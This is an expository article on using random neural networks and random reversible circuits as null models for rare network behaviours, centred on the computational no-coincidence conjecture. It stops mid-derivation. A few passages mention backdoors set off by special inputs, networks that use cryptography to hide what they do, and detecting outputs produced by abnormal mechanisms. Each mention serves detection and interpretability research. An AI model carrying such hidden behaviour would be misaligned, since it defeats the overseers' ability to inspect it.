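# Random neural networks as a null model for claims about how neural networks behave

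## Why a claim about a network's behaviour needs a probability distribution

A random neural network is an untrained network whose weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Researchers use such networks as a null model, a probability distribution that gives the frequency of a behaviour when nothing in particular produces it. If a trained network does something odd, they can then check how often random networks do the same. A rival proposal is to use random Boolean circuits, which are assemblies of logic gates acting on zeros and ones, and some researchers doubt that random networks are a good baseline at all. The dispute matters for AI safety because much of what people want to know about an AI system has the form "it never does this".

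### How surprising is "never"?

Suppose a network reads n values, each −1 or +1, and returns a list of numbers. Someone runs it on all 2^n possible inputs and finds that the first m numbers in the list are never all negative at once. How surprising this is depends on how often it would happen by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, use a property of this kind in their case for random networks.

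The simplest null model to try is a random function, a function whose outputs on different inputs are independent draws. Let each of the m tested outputs be negative half the time, independently of the others. A single input then gives m negatives with chance p = 2^−m and avoids them with chance 1 − p. Over N inputs these chances multiply, so the event never occurs with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN).

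The approximation comes from ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. It is always slightly higher than the exact probability. The expected number of occurrences is pN. The chance of seeing none is about 37% (1/e) if that number is one, and practically zero if it is a thousand.

With n = 4 the network has 16 inputs. For m = 2, p is 1/4, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is four. The chance of none is (3/4)^16, or about 1%, compared with 1.8% from the approximation. For m = 4, p is 1/16, the expected number is one, and the chance of none is 36%. The claim that no input gives an all-negative output is therefore mildly surprising when m = 2 and unremarkable when m = 4. The gap grows rapidly with network size. With n = 20 and m = 10, the expected number is 1,024 among about a million inputs, and the chance of none is around 10^−445.

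A large number of inputs is not enough to make it surprising that a behaviour never occurs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) apply the same arithmetic to SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs, and ask whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. Each of the 2^256 inputs has a 2^−256 chance of doing so, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and the chance that there are none is again about 1/e.

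All of this assumes that a function's outputs on different inputs are independent. Suppose instead that each function gives the same output on every input, and the output varies only between functions. Any single input still gives two negatives a quarter of the time, but the chance of never seeing them rises from 1% to 75%, because the sixteen inputs now amount to one draw. Real families of circuits come close to this. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, says that some of the most natural ways of drawing a Boolean circuit at random mostly yield circuits that always output 0 or always output 1. Under such a distribution, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input is hardly more surprising than a coin that lands heads.

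Scientists who study other complex systems have the same problem. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, studied synergy, the information that two sources carry about a target only when they are read together. They generated 10,000 random systems at each of two levels of total information, and found that high synergy was rare at the lower level but the norm at the higher one. Because a raw synergy figure therefore means little, they draw many systems that share the real system's total information but are otherwise random, and report where the real one falls among them. Brain researchers do something similar with maps of neural connections. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* describes how they estimate a P value as the proportion of randomised networks in which a feature is more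 extreme than in the real brain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brings the practice to neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead fish "responding" to photographs of people. The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with fully random weights. A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, predicted with some success whether a sentence was favourable. That looks like a discovery about the model when the baseline is coin-flipping, but it is the result to expect when the baseline is random networks.

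Drawing random networks and counting how many show the behaviour works well when the behaviour is not too rare. With B draws, the smallest possible P value is 1/(B + 1), which is just under 5% for 20 draws. But no feasible number of draws can give a P value as small as 10^−445. Calculating one that small requires a formula, and therefore a null model simple enough to derive the formula from.

### The random network

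A multilayer network, also called a multilayer perceptron, passes a list of n numbers through ℓ layers of n neurons each. The number n is its width and ℓ its depth. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before. This sum is its preactivation. The neuron then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, and hands the result on. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing zᵢ(t) for the preactivation of neuron i in layer t, and xⱼ for the inputs,

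zᵢ(1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(1) xⱼ

zᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(t) σ(zⱼ(t − 1)) for t = 2, …, ℓ.

Dunbar and Aaronson treat the preactivations of the last layer as the network's outputs. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, to each sum, but Dunbar and Aaronson set it to zero for their main result. The weights Wᵢⱼ(t) are then the only source of randomness. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C/n, where C is a constant.

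The division by n keeps the numbers at a steady size. A preactivation is a sum of n terms, so its variance is about n times that of a single term, and a network of width 256 with undivided weights would inflate the variance by a factor in the hundreds at every layer. With variance C/n, the width cancels. What remains is to choose C so that it makes up for whatever the activation function takes away. ReLU halves the mean square of a standard Gaussian input, so C = 2 restores it, and 2/n is the variance that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use for their ReLU networks. Dunbar and Aaronson generalise the rule to any activation function by setting C to 1 divided by the mean of σ(z)² over a standard Gaussian z. (In the first layer they use C = 1, for inputs whose mean square is 1, as it is for any list of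 −1s and +1s.)

Both papers' settings follow Kaiming initialisation, a 2015 recipe for choosing the weights at the start of training. Training makes a long series of small corrections to the weights, and in practice it starts from a draw much like the one above. This is the main reason why untrained networks are the obvious candidates for a null model. An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but has seen none of the data, so a behaviour common among untrained networks can be explained without reference to what the trained network learned. Conversely, the Alignment Research Center gives the low loss of a model such as GPT-4 (loss is the measure of error that training reduces) as an example of a surprising property, because it is far below the loss of a random network.

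*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other baselines that suit different questions, including networks with only one block of weights redrawn and networks partway through training. Randomising every weight is the most direct choice, and its mathematics is the best understood.

A random network does not necessarily behave like a random function. All its outputs come from one set of weights, so they may well be related. Dunbar and Aaronson's main theorem is about which activation functions make this relation fade in deep, wide networks.

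### Random weights and random inputs

"The average output of a random network" can mean two things. It can mean the average over the choice of weights for a fixed input, which physicists call an annealed average. It can also mean the average over inputs for fixed weights, called a quenched average, which is a property of one particular network.

The annealed average, taken over networks for a fixed input, can be very different from the quenched average, taken over inputs for a fixed network. One example is a wide ReLU network with a single hidden layer, weights of variance 2/n and standard Gaussian inputs. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer reverses the output, and the reversed weights are exactly as probable as the originals, so the annealed average is zero for every input. The quenched average is generally not zero. ReLU activations are never negative, and in this network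 they average about 0.56. Multiplying them by the last layer's weights and summing gives an average output of typical size 0.8, positive in some networks and negative in others. Wu and colleagues set out to estimate this quenched average. Their algorithms receive the weights of one network and have to find its mean output over random inputs. They then average the squared error over many networks to measure the algorithms' accuracy.

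The claim about all-negative outputs involves both kinds of randomness. If we fix an input to a tanh network and redraw the weights, then given the activations in the last hidden layer, the m tested outputs are independent Gaussians centred on zero. All m are therefore negative with probability exactly 2^−m, whatever the width or depth. If we fix the network instead and m is at least 2, the fraction of inputs that give m negatives can differ from one network to the next, and only its average over networks has to equal 2^−m. The claim that a network "never" gives m negatives means that this fraction is 0 for that network. The null model therefore has to give the share of networks for which this is true. That share depends on how the outputs on many inputs vary together, so averages over one input at a time cannot determine it. For example, the constant functions above have the same single-input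 average as a random function but a very different chance of "never".

### Coincidences and reasons

Suppose a property is calculated to have a probability of 10^−445, but a network has it anyway. The natural conclusion is that something about the network produces the property, not that such an unlikely event happened by chance. Mathematicians routinely reason this way. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) calls this the no-coincidence principle: if an apparent "outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

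One of Gowers's main examples is π. Mathematicians are confident that π is normal, which means roughly that every digit, and every string of digits, turns up as often as it would in a random sequence, but they are nowhere near a proof. No one has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1. The null model treats the digits as independent draws in which each digit has a 1/10 chance. The Alignment Research Center asks readers to imagine that 3s made up 11% of the digits. In a million random digits, the number of 3s typically differs from 100,000 by about 300. A count of 110,000 would differ by more than thirty times that, and people would want to know why. Gowers argues that there is probably no bias, because a bias would need a reason, nobody can think of one, and trillions of computed digits show no sign of any.

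The weights of a given network are fixed, as the digits of π are, but we can still speak of chance if we treat the network as a member of a class. Gowers illustrates this with a number. He took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to one million and put the chance that the result was prime at about 7%, the proportion of primes in that range. The result was 1,006,441, which is prime. The 7% describes the class of numbers that he could have picked in similarly arbitrary ways. If he had taken the last five digits, the result would have been even, and the right class would have been a different one. A null model defines that class for a particular network.

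Gowers limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements. Without this limit, every network's table of outputs would call for a reason. A network with n = 4 and m = 2 produces 32 signs over its 16 inputs. A random function has about a one in four billion chance of producing any particular table of 32 signs, far below the 1% chance of "never all negative", yet every network produces some such table. An improbable property therefore calls for a reason only if one can state it without first looking at the network's outputs.

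Where the principle applies, the reason can be hard to find. The number e^(π√163) lies within a trillionth of a whole number, which would be very unlikely for an arbitrary combination of π, e and a square root. Advanced number theory explains this by writing the number as a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are tiny.

Estimates of chance like these are heuristic arguments, which reach a best guess by assuming that events are independent unless someone has shown a dependence. They are weaker than proofs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 being prime were independent events, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all. Known relations between the two events, chiefly that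 x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise the estimate by about 30%. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is false because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic estimate can therefore be wrong by chance or because of a relation between the events that no one had noticed yet, and its probabilities account only for the first kind of error.

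The estimate of exp(−pN) for a network is provisional in the same way. It holds until somebody finds that the outputs on different inputs are related, and if a network does have the improbable property, one would look for a relation of that sort. The Alignment Research Center has formally conjectured, for circuits, that a short explanation of this kind always exists.

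## The case for abstract circuits

The Alignment Research Center formulated its conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025. It chose Boolean circuits because it wanted a setting that was simple to define but rich enough to contain many kinds of outrageous coincidences. Defining a circuit requires no choice of activation function or variance, and a lot of mathematics can be translated into statements about circuits. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A circuit can take five numbers k, p, q, a and b as input and output 1 if p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly if, for every k above 1, there are p and q above 1 such that the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1.

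### The conjecture

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit is a bijection, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, so the whole circuit is a permutation of bit strings. Suppose the circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. (Here n is a third of the number of bits, not the width of a network.) Call the circuit zero-avoiding if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The circuit that flips every bit is zero-avoiding, because it turns n final zeros into n final ones.

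The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a verifier, an algorithm that reads a circuit and an advice string and accepts or rejects in polynomial time, such that

- for every zero-avoiding circuit, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

"Polynomial" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The Center suspects that the advice could be much shorter, barely longer than the circuit's description.

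The advice string corresponds to Gowers's "reason". For the bit-flipping circuit, the string could state that each of the last n bits passes through a single NOT gate. The advice need not amount to a proof, because the verifier may also accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding, provided they are uncommon among random circuits. In fact, it has to accept some. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so the expected number whose output also ends in n zeros is one, as in the SHA-256 example, and about 1/e of such circuits are zero-avoiding by chance. The verifier has to accept those. If the untouched bits are the only notable thing about them, the same advice will make it accept the rest as well.

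The Center's random reversible circuits have n² layers. Each layer randomly sorts the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a bijection on three bits, chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 possibilities. The Center thinks other ways of generating circuits would work as well if the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs thoroughly. However, the best-known reversible gate, the Toffoli gate, would not be enough by itself. It flips one bit when two others are both 1, so a circuit of Toffoli gates alone sends the all-zeros string to itself. Such a circuit can never be zero-avoiding, so the conjecture would be trivially true for it.

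### Too rare for any circuit

To estimate how often a circuit is zero-avoiding by chance, the Center models the circuit as a uniformly random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are N = 2^(2n) such inputs, and each output ends in n zeros with probability p = 2^−n. The expected number of inputs that break the property is pN = 2^n, so the earlier formula puts the chance that there are none at about

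exp(−pN) = exp(−2^n).

No two inputs to a permutation share an output, so the outputs are not quite independent, but an exact count lowers the estimate only by a factor of about e. For n = 10 the chance is around 10^−445, the same as in the earlier example of a network with 20 inputs and ten tested outputs.

Such a small chance is still not enough for the conjecture, which requires advice for every zero-avoiding circuit, including any that avoid zero by luck. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will, and they need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is unlikely to happen anywhere among all the cases that can be described equally briefly. For circuits, the chance of being zero-avoiding therefore has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of circuits.

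At n = 10 the property fails this test. The Center's recipe can produce about 10^6,400 different circuits, so if each behaved like an independent random permutation, nearly 10^6,000 of them would be zero-avoiding by chance. At n = 20 there are about 10^56,000 circuits, but the chance that any one is zero-avoiding has fallen to about 10^−455,000, so one would expect none. The expected number falls below one at about n = 16. The margin keeps growing after that, because the number of bits needed to describe a circuit grows like a power of n, while the 2^n in the exponent of the chance doubles each time n increases by one. This count does not cover circuits with exponentially many gates, but a verifier allowed polynomial time in the circuit's size can try every input to those.

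The Center notes that exp(−2^n) is not the real frequency of zero-avoiding circuits. The recipe can produce the bit-flipping circuit, so at n = 20 at least one circuit in 10^56,000 is zero-avoiding, far more than the one in 10^455,000 that exp(−2^n) gives. The Center argues from this gap that if luck cannot account for the zero-avoiding circuits that exist, something in their structure must.

A little experimental evidence supports the belief. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center who co-wrote *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, reports that in small reversible circuits drawn at random from the zero-avoiding ones, the reason they avoid zeros was obvious at a glance. He acknowledges that this leaves large circuits open, and for those the belief rests mostly on the intuition it was meant to support.

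### Two versions that failed

The Center's first attempt used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. As noted earlier, natural ways of sampling such circuits mostly give constant functions, so the property is not surprising. Even if random circuits behaved like random functions, a verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few fixed inputs and accept if it output 1 every time. Seven inputs would be enough, since a random function outputs 1 on all seven with probability 1/128, which is below 1%. The conjecture would then be true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

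The second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. A random function is again expected to output all zeros on 2^n inputs, so the chance that it never does is again exp(−2^n). Testing no longer helps, because only one input in 2^n gives the forbidden output and a verifier would need about 2^n tries to find one. But a circuit could still give the same output for every input.

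Reversible circuits cannot collapse, because a permutation produces each output exactly once. For the same reason, every permutation outputs all zeros for some input, so the final version of the conjecture places a condition on the input as well as the output. The Center says it is not committed to this version and would revise it again if someone found another verifier that succeeds just by testing inputs.

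### The difference between 99% and 100%

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether a circuit D with n input bits and one output bit outputs 1 on some input. Any such input is a certificate. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is a coNP problem, because a single input that violates the property proves that the answer is "no".

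It is also coNP-hard, meaning that every problem in coNP translates into it. The Alignment Research Center shows this by turning D into a reversible circuit D′ on three blocks of n bits:

D′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1
D′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z with every bit flipped) if D(x) = 0.

An input that ends in n zeros has z = 00…0. If D(x) = 1, the output ends in the same zeros, so D′ is not zero-avoiding. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So D′ is zero-avoiding exactly when D outputs 0 on every x, which means D is unsatisfiable. The word "satisfiable" in the post's footnote is a mistake, because the post's own construction gives the opposite and a proof of coNP-hardness needs unsatisfiability.

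If 99% is replaced with 100%, the 100% has to refer to the circuits that are not zero-avoiding, because a few random circuits are zero-avoiding and must have advice. The verifier would then accept with suitable advice exactly when a circuit is zero-avoiding, so the advice would be a certificate. Every coNP problem would have short certificates for "yes" answers, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such certificates exist. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

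The 1% allowance makes the verifier's job much easier, because it has to reject only circuits that look thoroughly random. A long random bit string almost certainly contains between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but some strings do not, and a claim about every string must also hold for those. With the allowance, the verifier can accept anything that looks odd. For instance, it could first count how often each type of gate occurs and accept any circuit with unusual proportions, without working out whether the oddity matters.

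### What is known about random reversible circuits

All of this assumes that random reversible circuits behave enough like random permutations. The main results that the Center cites come from Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*. They study approximate k-wise independence. A distribution over permutations has this property, with error ε, if for any k different inputs the joint distribution of the outputs is within ε of the distribution that a truly random permutation would give. (The distance is total variation, the largest gap in probability for any event.)

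Let b be the number of bits, so b = 3n in the conjecture. Gay and colleagues place the bits on a line and apply layers of random three-bit gates to neighbouring bits in a brickwork pattern. They prove that a depth of b·k², up to logarithmic factors, gives k-wise independence with error 2^(−bk). On a square grid, a depth of √b·k³, again up to logarithmic factors, gives error 2^(−√b·k), provided k is at most 2^(O(√b)). In both layouts the dependence on b is the best possible, because in a shallower circuit some bits could not influence others.

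Other results cover gates that act on any three bits. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) gives a bound of about b·k·log(1/ε) gates for k up to 2^(b/50). *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) gives a bound proportional to b⁴k gates for every k.

The estimate exp(−2^n) treats all 2^(2n) relevant inputs as independent, so k would have to be 2^(2n), for which the known bounds require exponentially many gates. A better theorem could not establish this independence for polynomial-size circuits, because there are too few of them to approximate a random permutation on that many inputs.

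Even k = 2 is still enough for a useful bound. Let X be the number of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros. Its mean is 2^n, and pairwise independence implies that its variance is at most about 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that X is zero is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is 2^n/2^(2n) = 2^−n. So for the brickwork circuits of Gay and colleagues, at depths only slightly greater than b, the zero-avoiding fraction is at most about 2^−n. Neyman had guessed that the fraction was exponentially small, without a proof. The bound falls below 1% once n reaches 7, which matters because the conjecture would contradict itself if more than 1% of random circuits were zero-avoiding. But at n = 20 the bound is about one in a million, which is still far larger than 10^−455,000.

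The Center also appeals to the stronger hypothesis that random reversible circuits of depth roughly n are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them from truly random permutations by querying them. Nobody has proved this, and one argument for it recently failed. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured in 2004 that composing simple local permutations always gives a pseudorandom permutation once the result is close to four-wise independent. Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025), in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, disproved this conjecture with an explicit counterexample, which they extended to k-wise independence for any constant k.

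Their counterexample is a special construction, so it leaves open whether circuits of uniformly random gates are pseudorandom. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, call that question "wide open", since a positive answer would imply P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Even a positive answer would not confirm exp(−2^n), because pseudorandomness concerns only what polynomial-time algorithms can detect, and finding an offending input by trial and error takes about 2^n attempts.

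### De Bona's amplification

The 99% in the conjecture is somewhat arbitrary. Neyman calls it a "kind-of lazy" way to avoid specifying how the resources the verifier needs depend on its error rate, and suspects that "all but an exponentially small fraction" would also work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) asks whether the 99% version implies stricter versions.

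The argument starts with a verifier that satisfies the conjecture. A circuit is a false alarm if it is not zero-avoiding but some advice makes the verifier accept it. At most about 1% of the circuits that are not zero-avoiding are false alarms. Recognising false alarms is an NP problem, because each one has a short certificate consisting of the advice and an input showing that the circuit is not zero-avoiding. Every NP problem can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a circuit is not zero-avoiding. So there is a polynomial-time procedure f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that is zero-avoiding exactly when C is not a false alarm.

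The new verifier accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. If C is zero-avoiding, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) is also zero-avoiding and good advice exists for both. If C is a false alarm, f(C) is not zero-avoiding, and the new verifier rejects C unless f(C) is also a false alarm.

If f(C) were like a typical random circuit that is not zero-avoiding, this would happen only 1% of the time, and one round would cut the false alarms a hundredfold. But f(C) is the product of a translation, which might carry over the very structure that made C a false alarm. De Bona therefore needs an extra assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. Roughly, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that one can always choose a translation under which at least a fraction δ of the false alarms turn into circuits that are not false alarms. After r rounds the false-alarm rate is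 then at most

10^−2 · (1 − δ)^r,

which falls below any chosen ε if r is large enough.

With δ = 0.1, getting down to one in a million takes 88 rounds. If each translation squares the length of the circuit's description, every round doubles the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time, so 88 rounds multiply it by about 3 × 10^26. The running time is still polynomial in the size of the circuit, but the bound is far too large to be useful in practice.

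De Bona finds the assumption reasonable, because translating by way of satisfiability would probably remove the telltale structure. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on De Bona's post, did not see why the assumption should be true. Hilton also found the amplified conjecture plausible in this form, so a proof without the assumption would hardly have lowered his confidence in the original.

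Neyman pointed out that if the resources the verifier needs grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), one could set the error rate ε below one divided by the number of circuits. The verifier would then never make a mistake, and it would remain efficient because the number of circuits is only exponential, so NP would equal coNP. Anyone who believes both the conjecture and NP ≠ coNP therefore has to expect the required resources to grow faster than log(1/ε) as the error rate falls.

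### Reasons for caring, and doubts

The Center has a theoretical and a practical interest in the verifier. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language and check them with an algorithm, but they have no comparable system for heuristic arguments. A verifier that satisfied the conjecture would be a step towards such a system, and the advice string would be the written argument.

The Center's practical aim is to explain all of a trained neural network's performance from its internal structure. It accepts Gowers's principle and therefore believes that such explanations exist. The explanations need not make sense to people. They would serve as input to other algorithms, for example to estimate the risk of very rare but harmful outputs, or to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output by an abnormal mechanism. The Center says that this research programme depends at least partly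 on the conjecture and that a refutation might lead it to change direction. It has not worked on the conjecture directly for some time, though, and its later work aims to estimate a network's behaviour at least as well as sampling does.

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and De Bona leans toward that view. One reason for doubt is that some facts seem to have no explanation shorter than the computation that establishes them. Every sufficiently strong formal system has true statements whose shortest proofs are extremely long, and a verifier might have similar limits. The usual reply is that the advice only has to show that a circuit differs from a typical random one in a way that might make it zero-avoiding. This requires much less than a proof, but it does not guarantee that polynomial-length advice will always be enough.

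The conjecture would be very hard to settle. If NP equalled coNP, it would be true, so refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that is zero-avoiding by sheer luck. Anyone who presented an explicit counterexample, a family of zero-avoiding circuits without short advice, would have to prove that the circuits are zero-avoiding, and that proof could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replies that this rules out only constructive refutations, since one might still show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying which one.

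The conjecture is therefore more useful as a precise statement of a belief than as a hypothesis to be tested soon. The Center published it partly for that reason, after finding that other researchers disagreed about the informal principle and that each side could offer little support for its view.

It is also less clear what the conjecture would show about networks. A language model's low error depends on many particular facts, such as that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". Neyman's best guess is that an explanation would have to contain these regularities too, so it would be very large and bear little resemblance to the NOT gates of the bit-flipping circuit. Even a proof for reversible circuits would not automatically apply to real networks. Real networks are not reversible, they compute with real numbers instead of bits, and their weights come from training, which starts from a random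 network rather than a random circuit.

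## The case for using networks themselves

In a paper from October 2025, revised in January 2026, Dunbar and Aaronson call random reversible circuits a good toy model, but they say the goal is to find out whether a no-coincidence conjecture holds for neural networks. They therefore propose stating the conjecture directly for random neural networks.

Their argument starts from the conjecture's purpose. Researchers can already read a model's internals to steer it or to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special input sets off, but they have little theory about when such methods work. No guarantee can cover every possible network, because someone can deliberately build one that uses cryptography to hide what it does. Researchers can still ask about typical networks, but what counts as "typical" depends on the probability distribution they choose. If the conjecture is true for that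 distribution, rare behaviours leave traces that a verifier can check. If it is false, inscrutable networks may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson would expect to find some inside the AI models that people use.

We learn more about AI models from either conclusion if the distribution is over networks. We then only have to generalize from random networks to trained ones, although that may well be the hardest step.

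Independent Gaussian weights are also a fairly neutral choice. They have the greatest entropy of any weight distribution with a given mean and variance, so they add no structure beyond those two numbers. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues gave this as a reason for using them to study what depth alone does to a network.

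Unlike a circuit, however, a network needs an activation function, and a bad choice ruins the null model. Deep random networks with ReLU activations have nearly the same defect as the circuits in the Alignment Research Center's first attempt, since they give almost the same output for every input of the same size. With tanh activations, the outputs of deep random networks on different inputs are close to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson's main theorem separates the activation functions that behave like tanh from those that do not.

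### The theorem

The theorem applies to the multilayer networks defined earlier, which have inputs of mean square 1, no biases, and weights of variance 1/n in the first layer and C/n in later layers. Here C = 1/E[σ(z)²], where E is the average over a standard Gaussian z. The theorem also assumes that no two inputs are scalar multiples of each other. Since all inputs have the same mean square, this excludes only duplicates and opposite pairs, x and −x.

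The activation function σ can be any nonlinear function for which E[σ(z)²] is finite. "Nonlinear" excludes only straight lines through the origin.

Fix a set of inputs and let the width grow. The theorem says that the outputs at depth ℓ then approach Gaussians with variance 1, and that the correlation between the outputs on any two of the inputs shrinks exponentially with ℓ if and only if

E[σ(z)] = 0.

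If this mean is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value instead. Jointly Gaussian variables with no correlation are independent, so a deep network with a zero-mean activation comes close to a random function on those inputs. A network with any other activation does not, however deep it is. Finite width adds corrections of order 1/n, which Dunbar and Aaronson count as a remaining advantage of circuits.

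### From one layer to the next

Take two inputs x and y. In the first layer, neuron i computes Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ for one and Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ for the other. Both sums use the same Gaussian weights, so the two preactivations are jointly Gaussian. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is

k₁ = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)/n.

If two inputs each consist of n values of −1 or +1 and differ in d places, their correlation is 1 − 2d/n. With n = 1,000, two inputs that differ in one place have a correlation of 0.998, and two that differ in half of their places have a correlation of 0.

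In the second layer each neuron applies fresh weights of variance C/n to the activations. If we hold those activations fixed, the neuron's preactivations for x and y are again jointly Gaussian, and their covariance is

(C/n) · Σⱼ σ(zⱼ(x)) σ(zⱼ(y)),

where zⱼ(x) is the first-layer preactivation of neuron j on input x. Apart from the factor C, this is an average over n neurons. The first-layer neurons have independent weights, so the terms are independent draws from one distribution, and as n grows the average approaches its expected value. Since C is 1/E[σ(z)²], the new correlation is k₂ = g(k₁), where

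g(k) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(u)²]

and u and v are standard Gaussians with correlation k. This function g is the correlation map. Setting v = u gives g(1) = 1, so the variance stays at 1 and the same step applies at every later layer. In an infinitely wide network, the correlation at depth ℓ is therefore g applied ℓ − 1 times to k₁. The weights have dropped out, and what happens to the correlation depends only on the activation function.

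### A power series without negative terms

The definition of g is hard to work with directly, because it averages a product of two nonlinear functions. Hermite polynomials simplify it. The first four are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

They are to Gaussian averages what sines and cosines are to periodic functions. The average of Heᵢ(z)Heⱼ(z) over a standard Gaussian is 0 if i and j differ and j! if they are equal, and any σ with a finite mean square is a sum

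σ(z) = a₀He₀(z) + a₁He₁(z) + a₂He₂(z) + …

Mehler's formula gives the average of Heᵢ(u)Heⱼ(v) when u and v are standard Gaussians with correlation k. The average is 0 if i and j differ, and j!·kʲ if they are equal. For j = 1 this is the definition of correlation, E[uv] = k. For j = 2 it gives E[(u² − 1)(v² − 1)] = 2k².

If we put the sum for σ into the definition of g, all the cross terms vanish and

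g(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + p₃k³ + …, with pⱼ = j!·aⱼ² / E[σ(z)²].

Each pⱼ contains a square, so none is negative, and they add up to 1 because g(1) = 1. Therefore g(k) is a weighted average of the powers of k, where each weight pⱼ is the jth Hermite polynomial's share of the activation function's mean square.

The activation σ(z) = z² − 1 is the simplest nonlinear example. All its weight is on j = 2, so g(k) = k² and each layer squares the correlation. A correlation of 0.998 falls below 0.001 after twelve layers.

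The coefficient that decides the theorem is p₀. Since He₀ is the constant 1, a₀ is simply the mean of the activation function, and

g(0) = p₀ = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²].

If a neuron's preactivations on two inputs are uncorrelated, the correlation one layer later is the squared mean of the activation divided by its mean square. An activation function with a positive mean adds the same positive amount, on average, to every neuron's activation on every input. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies these shared amounts by the same weights for every input, so its preactivations all include a common contribution.

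### Where the correlation settles

A correlation that a layer leaves unchanged is a fixed point of g, where the graph of g meets the diagonal. There is always one at k = 1, because two identical inputs stay identical. Dunbar and Aaronson use the shape of the graph to find the others. Between 0 and 1, every power of k is convex (it curves upwards or is straight), so g is convex too. A convex curve that is not a straight line can meet the diagonal at most twice, so g has at most one other fixed point between 0 and 1.

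The slope of g at 1 determines whether this second fixed point exists. If the slope is at most 1, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left of 1, so every layer raises the correlation towards 1. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1. At k = 0 its height is p₀, which is on or above the diagonal, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere in between. Correlations on either side of the crossing move towards it.

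The crossing is at 0 exactly when g(0) = p₀ = 0, which means that the activation function has zero mean. In that case, the slope at 1 is always greater than 1 for a nonlinear function, because the slope is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, the coefficients from p₁ onwards add up to 1, and at least one coefficient after p₁ is positive.

A short bound gives the speed. When p₀ = 0, each power of k beyond the first is at most k² in size, so

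|g(k)| ≤ |k| · (p₁ + (1 − p₁)|k|).

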